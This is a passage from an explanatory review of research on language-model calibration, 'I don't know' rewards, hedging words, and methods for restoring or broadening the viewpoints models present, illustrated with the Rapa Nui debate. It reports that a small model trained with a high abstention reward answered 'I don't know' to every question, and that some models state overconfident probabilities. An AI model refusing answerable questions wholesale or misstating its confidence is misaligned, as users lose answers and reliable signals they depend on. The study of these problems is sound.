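Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tested a similar scoring rule in training. Two small models answered multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one −1, and "I don't know" earned an amount that the researchers varied. If that amount is a, answering pays only when the chance of being right is above (1 + a)/2. The table shows that threshold and the percentage of answers that were right, wrong and "I don't know":

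| Reward for "I don't know" | Chance needed to answer | Qwen-3-4B: right / wrong / don't know | Granite-3.3-2B: right / wrong / don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

With a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, the threshold equals the chance of guessing correctly among four options, so abstaining never improves the expected score, and neither model abstained. With a reward of 0.3, Granite answered "I don't know" to every question, which is the most extreme form of uniform hedging. It scored 0.3 points per question, whereas answering every question at its original accuracy would have lost about 0.06 points per question.

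Qwen did better. Before training, and with no option to abstain, it got 67.5% of the questions right and 32.5% wrong. With the highest reward for abstaining, wrong answers fell by 22 percentage points, but right answers fell by nearly 20. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If it does as much harm as a right answer does good, the average score barely rises, from 0.35 to 0.38. If it does three times as much harm, the score rises from −0.30 to 0.17.

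The method did not work by itself on open-ended mathematics problems. Granite almost never answered "I don't know" to them before training, so there was hardly anything for the reward to reinforce. Jha and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned the model on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". Wrong answers then fell from 50% to 26%, and right ones from 50% to 35%. Random replacement teaches a model to use the phrase but not when to use it, so the model has to learn that from the later reinforcement. The test sets contained only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be noise.

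### Evidence that models can judge their own chances

None of these methods would help much if models had no idea which of their answers were likely to be wrong. Tian and colleagues found early evidence that they do. They compared the share of ten sampled answers that agreed with the most common one against the probability a model stated when asked. These are GPT-4's calibration errors on three sets of factual questions:

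| Source of the confidence figure | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten sampled answers | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated probability, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated probabilities, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

The stated probabilities were better calibrated than the sampled ones, so asking for probabilities recovered some of the information that tuning had removed from GPT-4's pattern of answers. Asking for four answers, each with a probability, improved calibration further on the two harder sets. This may have worked mainly by making GPT-4 less confident in general, because on TruthfulQA a measure of its accuracy on the answers it was surest about barely changed, from 0.622 with one guess to 0.619 with four.

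Newer models vary widely. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 of them 200 private multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Picking one of the four options at random and stating 25% would earn a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better), and five of the models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Gemini was the most accurate model, at 82.7%, so Claude matched its score with fewer correct answers.

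A quarter of the questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Models tended to state 25% confidence on these, even though they guessed right far more often. The better models were therefore underconfident when a question looked unanswerable. ffrench-Constant and colleagues reasonably consider this preferable to overconfidence. But it resembles the reflexive middle answer, in which confidence depends on the type of question.

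Overconfidence remains common elsewhere. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was about 98%, while about 82% of its answers were right. Nearly all of its answers fell in the top confidence band, so a user could not have used the ratings to pick out the doubtful ones. Claude Fable 5's ratings covered more of the scale and were closer to calibrated. On logical proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found no well-calibrated model. The best three, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, had average calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13, although GPT-5.2's accuracy at its highest confidence rating matched that rating almost exactly.

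All of those questions had known answers, but Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, used open problems. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and gave each a probability of success. The researchers removed 13 after an audit and had it attempt the other 87. When a conjecture it settled was paired with one it didn't, the settled one had the higher stated probability about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model could therefore partly rank its own prospects on questions whose answers no text contained. This does not show that its probabilities were calibrated, because a model can rank problems correctly and still state every probability too high.

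### What forecasting adds

Forecasting is the closest large-scale test of judgement under uncertainty. The evidence is incomplete, informed people disagree, and nobody can look up the answer, but events eventually settle the question.

Wilson (2026) compared AI forecasting systems with professional forecasters in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a report for the forecasting platform Metaculus. A team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, too little to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). The professionals' lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals individually finished ahead of every bot.

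The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion in a July 2026 post, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from a single round in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. The institute had already listed this as a caveat. The objection does not apply to Metaculus, where people and bots answered the same questions in the same season.

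These results make it hard to argue that language models can't weigh incomplete evidence, but they are weaker evidence of what a chat model does by default. The leading system on ForecastBench splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines forecasts from several models. Its developers built it to produce probabilities that would later be scored. A chatbot asked about Easter Island answers in prose, and no later event will show whether it expressed the right amount of confidence.

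### Hedging words and internal confidence

Most users never ask for a number, so they judge a model's confidence from words such as "probably" and "perhaps". Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 choose from a list of such phrases, and converted them into probabilities using a survey of how people interpret them. GPT-4's calibration error on TruthfulQA was 0.241 with the survey's values, and fell to 0.082 when they used its actual accuracy for each phrase instead, measured on separate questions from the same set. GPT-4's accuracy therefore differed from what most people would expect from its phrases, but a listener could correct for the difference within one set of questions.

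Would the same correction work on other subjects? Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 datasets. For every sentence in an answer, they generated further answers to the same question and estimated the model's confidence as

1 − (share of the further answers that contradict the sentence)

They then averaged this over all the sentences containing a given phrase to find what confidence the phrase stood for in that model and dataset. For GPT-5, these averages predicted confidence on new questions with a typical error of 0.11 in the same dataset and 0.26 in a different one. A reader who had learned how much confidence "I think" indicates in GPT-5's answers on one subject would therefore often misjudge its confidence on another.

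Gemini 3.1 Pro had an error of only 0.12 across datasets, partly because its phrases all meant nearly the same thing, which made them easy to translate consistently but barely informative. Within a dataset, the confidence behind its different phrases typically varied by only about 8% of the average.

Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order from one dataset to the next, but much of that consistency came from sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the correlation between rankings dropped from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Readers of such a model's answers can learn something from whether it hedges, but not much from which hedge it uses. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) also judged hedging words unreliable, and *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*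 (2026) cites several other studies that agree.

If a model always writes the balanced answer "scholars disagree about the cause", its other answers won't contradict that sentence, and the method's formula will give it a confidence of 1. That score is correct for the claim that scholars disagree, but it doesn't measure how likely either cause is.

Models may hold more information about their own uncertainty than their wording conveys. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters just before they produced the first word of a response. They subtracted the score of the most likely word to begin an abstention, such as "Unsure", from that of the most likely word to begin an answer. The difference was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about which questions they couldn't answer, but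 they still leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable ones.

Nguyen and colleagues traced this to a small part of each network, typically about 5% of its components. Components in the earlier layers favored answering, and later ones counteracted this, often too weakly. A small separate classifier that used these components' activity chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the model did. So at least some unfounded answers occur because the model fails to use available information, and further training might correct this.

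One of the three datasets consisted of questions with no definitive answer, and the study counted abstention as correct for all of them. That rule is sensible for questions about an unknowable future, but it would also reward a model for not saying which side of a dispute has better evidence.

### Testing calibration when a dispute never resolves

Every measure of calibration above requires knowing which answer was right. For many contested questions nobody will ever find out, but there are still ways to find faults in a model's confidence.

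Researchers could test the model's calibration on similar disputes that new evidence later settled, such as historical or medical questions. They would use a model whose training data stops before the settlement and score the probabilities it gives. Medical guidelines that changed would be a good source. However, disputes that get settled may differ from those that don't, probably because they had more evidence to begin with, so a model that is calibrated on settled disputes could still be overconfident on open ones.

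Narrower questions within an unresolved dispute can also be checked. A survey of archaeologists could test the claim in a model's answer that most of them now reject a collapse on Rapa Nui before European contact, though it couldn't show whether the collapse happened. A model could also forecast whether the next genetic study will reject a crash in the 1600s, and that forecast could be scored against the study's result.

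Testers can check a model's consistency without knowing the correct answer. Suppose a model gives an account a 90% chance of being true when asked in English and a 30% chance when asked in Spanish. Its average Brier score, where lower is better, will be 0.25 if the account is true and 0.45 if it is false. If it had said 60% both times, the scores would have been 0.16 and 0.36. Inconsistency therefore worsens the model's score by 0.09 whether or not the account is true. Testers can apply the same reasoning to different wordings of a question, or check that the probabilities of an account and its denial add up to one.

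Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, compared models' stated confidence with their internal probabilities. Each model rated 12 health claims on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and gave its confidence. For the two models whose internal probabilities they could read, they calculated

stated confidence − (1 − H)

where H measures how widely the model's probability was spread over the seven ratings, from 0 for a single rating to 1 for an even spread. If a model is split equally between two ratings, H is about 0.36, so a claim of 90% confidence would exceed its internal certainty by 0.26. By this measure Qwen3.5-9B's stated confidence was well out of line with its internal certainty, while Llama 3.3 70B's was close. The check reveals a mismatch within the model but doesn't show which figure is nearer the truth. It would also count a model as completely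 certain if it put all its probability on "neutral".

A model that gives every account a 50% chance passes all the consistency tests. To detect this, testers have to change the evidence and check whether the answer changes. Qi and Lerman did something similar when they challenged each model with a counter-claim, attributed to sources ranging from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization and to studies ranging from a small pilot to a large randomised trial. The models barely changed their answers in response to clearly false claims and changed them more for exaggerated ones, which is roughly what a careful reader would do. But when the evidence was weak, a more authoritative source alone produced a larger shift. For a contested question, a stricter test would keep the source fixed and add or remove one real finding, such as the Rapa Nui genomes. A model that answered "historians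 disagree" every time would not be expressing uncertainty about the evidence.

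## Whether the omitted viewpoints can be brought back

A chat model that leaves out a view may still be able to explain it, in which case a better prompt can bring the view back. If training has damaged that ability, the developer has to retrain the model or the user has to supply the missing material. One way to tell the difference is to ask for the view by name. If a model gives the ecocide theory of Rapa Nui by default but accurately explains the genetic evidence against it when asked, the model has omitted that evidence but can still explain it.

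This check helps only people who already know what is missing. Someone who has never heard of the genetic studies can't ask about them, so researchers have also looked for prompts that bring out alternatives the user hasn't named.

### Asking for several answers at once

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking a model for several answers, usually about five, with a probability for each. The researchers reason that a tuned model gives the most typical response to a request. For a request for one joke about coffee, that is a particular joke, but for a request for five jokes with probabilities, it is a varied set, which should resemble the spread of jokes in the base model's training text. A user can also ask for only low-probability answers to get more unusual ones.

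In poems, stories and jokes, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one text at a time, and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. On open-ended questions with many valid answers, it gave a broader and more balanced spread of answers. The chat model could therefore still produce much of the variety missing from its usual answers in these tasks. But the diversity score measures how similar pairs of texts are, so it doesn't show that the method would bring back two-thirds of the base model's viewpoints on a contested question.

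The probabilities may add little to the request for several answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, compared the method with simply asking for every answer the model could think of. Their measure adds up the quality of all the distinct answers and divides it by the best possible total. For questions with a fixed set of answers, such as the days of the week, this is the share of the set that the model found. The table gives the scores, in per cent, after 50 answers:

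| Request | Fixed answers, Llama 8B | Fixed answers, GPT-4o | Open-ended, Llama 8B | Open-ended, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List every answer | 88.6 | 89.8 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| List every answer with its probability | 89.8 | 84.3 | 9.2 | 8.7 |
| *Verbalized Sampling*'s original prompt | 79.2 | 68.6 | 9.1 | 7.3 |

The plain list did best in three of the four columns. Removing the request for probabilities from the original prompt did not raise its score in any column, so that prompt probably did worst because of other differences in its wording.

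Asking for a list makes a model's answers much more varied. On a set of real users' open-ended requests, a typical model gave about 14 distinct answers when it wrote 50 one at a time, and about 28 when it wrote them as a list. But the average quality score fell from 4.9 to 3.7 out of 10, and answers further down a list tended to be worse. None of these requests concerned a contested question, but the same decline could leave a less common view with a short, badly argued entry near the end.

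Asking a different model may also help. Liu and colleagues tested 18 open models and found that none was best for every request. The best single model scored 23.8%, while choosing the best model for each request would have scored 33.0%. Nobody knows in advance which model will be best for a given request, and a program the researchers trained to predict this scored 26.3%.

The stated probabilities are meant to describe how typical each answer is, not how likely it is to be true. In one illustration in *Verbalized Sampling*, a model names California with a probability of 0.25 and Vermont with 0.12, though the two are equally correct examples of a US state. Similarly, a model might put 0.6 beside the ecocide theory because so many texts repeat it, and 0.05 beside an account that the evidence supports better. Someone who wants to know how likely each account is to be true has to ask for that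 probability separately, and the reply is useful only if the model is well calibrated.

### When a model can no longer present the other side

Prompts can fail to bring back an omitted viewpoint if training has gone far enough. Dierking and colleagues distinguished two effects in the experiments that trained models toward one side of a cultural divide. "Default collapse" means that a model nearly always takes one side when the question doesn't specify a perspective. "Steerability loss" means that it can no longer take the other side when told to.

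Each of the 2,953 questions in these experiments has two reasonable answers, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving the itinerary open. The questions cover six cultural dimensions: hierarchy or equal standing, the individual or the group, predictability or flexibility, achievement or quality of life, long-term or short-term benefits, and indulgence or restraint. For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model toward each side, 12 copies in all. They set aside every question about work and family, and a third of the rest, for testing.

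They took three measurements on the test questions:

- Default behaviour is the share of questions on which the model favours the trained side after a neutral prompt.
- Steerability is the share on which it follows an instruction to take one side and also follows the opposite instruction.
- Recognition is the share on which it can tell which answer matches each side.

A model that always picks the same answer scores zero for steerability, although it obeys half of the instructions. These are the averages for Llama 3.1:

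| Stage | Favours the trained side | Steerability | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After one-sided fine-tuning | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After further training on recognition | 90% | 95% | 94% |

The starting figure is 50% because one copy was trained toward each side. The losses were almost the same on the held-back questions about work and family.

The loss was less complete than the multiple-choice results suggest. The researchers also asked the models to answer in their own words, and a language model rated the position of each answer on a seven-point scale. When told to argue for the side that the fine-tuning opposed, Llama scored 6.28 before the fine-tuning and 5.12 afterwards, where 7 means full compliance and 4 means a balanced answer. The fine-tuned model could still argue for that side, but less strongly, even though it almost never chose that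 side's answer when given two options.

The DPO results show that a model with a narrow range of default answers can still give others. After training, GPT-4.1 mini favoured the trained side almost every time at every setting of the penalty weight β, but its steerability stayed above 80% with β at 2 and fell below 25% with β at 0.05. Two models with nearly identical default answers can therefore differ greatly in whether a user can get other answers from them.

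Dierking and colleagues also tested the effect of disagreement among raters by reversing the preferred answer on a random share of the training questions. They used RLHF with a very weak penalty (β = 0.001). The final models favoured the trained side on 92% of test questions when the preferences were unanimous, 93% when they split 75–25, and 70% when they split 55–45. This supports the claim that tuning can turn a majority preference into nearly all of a model's answers. In the 75–25 case, most reward models scored the majority's answer higher on nearly every question, so the minority view was already missing from the scores before the chat model's training began.

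The RLHF figures are less certain than those for fine-tuning, because the final models on average put less than half of their probability on the two permitted answers. In free writing, models trained with a weaker penalty (β = 0.001) ended up easier to steer than those trained with a stronger one (β = 0.1).

The near-zero steerability does not describe deployed chat models, because the training was deliberately one-sided. A smaller experiment used real survey questions on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans disagree. Before any one-sided training, the model gave the liberal group's answer 82% of the time and could be steered to either group's answer on only 46% of questions. Fine-tuning toward one group reduced that share to 31%. So a model can have trouble presenting political groups' views even before one-sided training, although part of the difficulty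 may be guessing how each group answered a particular survey.

### Repairing recognition

A model might fail to give the opposing answer because it can't identify that answer, or because it identifies the answer but doesn't follow the instruction. In most of the failures in the cultural experiments, the model had also failed to identify the answer. The researchers therefore trained the narrowed Llama models only to identify which answer matched a described principle, not to adopt a view.

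Steerability rose from 0.9% to 95%, while the models still favoured the trained side on 90% of neutral questions. On the political survey questions, steerability rose from 31% to 66%, which is also higher than before the one-sided training. A developer may therefore be able to restore access to a view without changing the default answer.

The repair had side effects. One of the 12 models stopped favouring its trained side, choosing it on only 35% of questions, and another gave a valid answer only 21% of the time when writing freely. The recognition prompts also resembled the steering prompts, so the models may have benefited partly from practising a similar task. The experiment does not prove that losing recognition caused the loss of steerability.

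The method also needs labelled examples of the missing view. The researchers had them because their dataset matched every answer to a side. For a historical dispute, someone would have to know the neglected account and write examples of it, which is hardest for the views that models are most likely to omit.

### Training a model to express more views

Restoring steerability helps users who ask for a particular view, but everyone else still gets the old default. Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching, which lets a developer set how often each view should appear. In theory, it maximises

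average reward − β × KL(tuned model, starting model) − λ × KL(shares of views, target shares)

where λ is the price of departing from the target. In the best solution, the share of each view is proportional to

(its share under ordinary RLHF)^(1 − a) × (its target share)^a, where a = λ/(λ + β)

The method changes how often each view appears. Among answers that express the same view, it keeps the proportions that ordinary RLHF would produce, so it does not favour worse-written ones.

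In the earlier example of raters who split 60–40 between A and B, ordinary RLHF with β at 0.1 gives A 98% of the time. With a 60–40 target, the new penalty lowers A's share to about 90% when λ is 0.1 and to about 68% when λ is 1. If β falls toward zero while λ stays at 1, A's share rises only to 69%, whereas under ordinary RLHF it would approach 100%.

The researchers tried the method in two small runs. In each, they rewarded one side of one cultural dimension and set a target distribution for another. The distance from the target, where zero is a perfect match, fell from 0.58 to 0.24 in one run and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the other. The rewarded dimension still became one-sided, as intended. The same language model judged the answers during training and in the final measurement, so some of the improvement may reflect that model's biases.

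In practice, the method counts views across all questions about the same dimension, because counting them separately for each question would need many more samples. A model could therefore meet a 50–50 target by always defending hierarchy on half of the questions and equality on the other half, and everyone who asked the same question would still read the same view. The researchers consider balance across questions the more natural goal, but it would not bring omitted views into answers about a single disputed event, such as the Rapa Nui collapse.

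In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained models to put several views into one answer. Their reward gives up to 1.5 points for covering a list of reference views, up to 0.3 for making the views distinct, and up to 0.2 for correct formatting. A similarity program matches each view in the answer to at most one on the list, so a model can't earn credit twice by rephrasing a point.

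Without the distinctness reward, answers kept getting longer during training as the model added text to cover more of the list. Adding the reward made their length level off and left coverage about the same. Giving distinctness as much weight as coverage reduced coverage by about a fifth on questions with five reference views.

On the researchers' own test questions, Qwen3-8B's average score for how well its answers expressed the reference views rose from 21.0 to 47.2. GPT-5.4 scored 39.2, even though its prompt explicitly asked for several views. The smaller model had an advantage because it was trained on similar questions with views from the same source, so the researchers also used an adjusted version of OvertonBench, an outside benchmark of how well answers represent different views. A score of 1 would mean full coverage.

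| Model | Social questions | Political questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, asked for several views | 0.462 | 0.376 | 0.441 |
| Qwen3-8B after the training, not asked | 0.449 | 0.363 | 0.428 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, asked for several views | 0.451 | 0.329 | 0.421 |
| Qwen3-8B before the training, asked for several views | 0.361 | 0.265 | 0.337 |

After training, a small model did nearly as well as a much stronger one and no longer needed a special prompt. But every model fell far short of full coverage and did worse on political questions. The scores come from an automatic judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they don't show whether people who hold the views would feel fairly represented. GPT-5.4 is also no longer OpenAI's newest model.

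Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, aimed for neutrality instead of a count of views. They adapted Wikipedia's policy on neutral writing and had four writers produce 300 examples on disputed topics, which annotators rated from 0 to 5. An answer that argued only for lowering the American drinking age scored 2, and one that gave both sides' arguments scored 4.

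The best training method was a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts only a small part of the model. Compared with the strongest alternative, it raised the share of neutral answers only slightly, from 97.06% to 99.08%, but it raised the share with supporting details from 60.25% to 85.21% and the share that avoided oversimplifying from 68.74% to 91.43%. An answer can evidently pass as neutral while including little about why people hold either position. The model did equally well on 30 topics outside its training data.

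### Measuring coverage and validity

An answer that lists more views is not necessarily better, because some of them may be ones that nobody holds. Checking an answer against views that people really hold, as Wu and Bodhwani ask, gives two separate fractions:

coverage = supported views in the answer / all supported views

validity = supported views in the answer / all views in the answer

Suppose a survey finds five views on car-free streets. An answer describes four of them and adds two that no respondent holds. Its coverage is 4/5, or 80%, and its validity is 4/6, or about 67%. A shorter answer with only two of the five views would have 40% coverage and 100% validity. Averaging coverage and validity into one score would hide that the first answer misinforms readers about the debate and the second leaves most of it out.

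The reward that Fu and colleagues used has no term for validity. In this example, the two invented views would not lower the model's score as long as they were well formatted and differed from the other four. They could raise it if the similarity program wrongly matched one of them to the missing fifth view. Subtracting points for unmatched views would discourage invention, but it would also penalize real views missing from the list.

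The quality of the list therefore limits both fractions. That study took its reference views from a dataset that a language model generated and people reviewed. If the language model overlooked an unfamiliar position, a chat model could reach 100% coverage without mentioning it. Asking people for their own views before showing them any model's answer would make a better list.

For methods that match shares of opinion, a good overall score can also hide errors about particular groups. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two figures gets the overall share right, at 50%, but is wrong about both groups. Their survey found only four studies of Overton pluralism that met its standards for human evidence, and none checked coverage separately by country or social group.

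### Who decides which views belong

All of these methods require someone to choose the views or the target shares. A developer could use opinion surveys, expert judgement or a panel of writers, and each would produce a different list. A public survey about Rapa Nui would probably include the ecocide theory because it is popular, while a panel of geneticists and archaeologists might include it only as a theory that recent evidence contradicts. Which topics are contested also depends on the country. Hoffmann and colleagues, who chose their topics from an American standpoint, note that gun control is a heated issue in the United States but not in Europe.

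Hoffmann and colleagues also left out topics with a scientific consensus, which avoids the hardest case. Under Wikipedia's policy, editors should show how much support each view has and not give a false impression of parity. Hoffmann and colleagues quote this rule but depart from it in one respect, giving a peer-reviewed study and a widespread moral position equal standing because they wanted readers to understand people with other views. That is reasonable for a question such as the drinking age, which is partly a dispute about what adults should be free to do. But for the question of whether a population crashed in the 1600s, it would treat a measurement and a conviction as the same kind of evidence.

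Whether a list misleads also depends on what the user asked. If the user asks "What do people believe happened on Rapa Nui?", the answer should give the popular theory and its rivals, and high coverage is a good standard. A user who asks "What happened on Rapa Nui?" needs the best-supported account, how certain it is, and the evidence that could overturn it. A model that answers this second question with a list of beliefs can score 100% on coverage and validity without telling the user that the genomes are evidence against a population crash.
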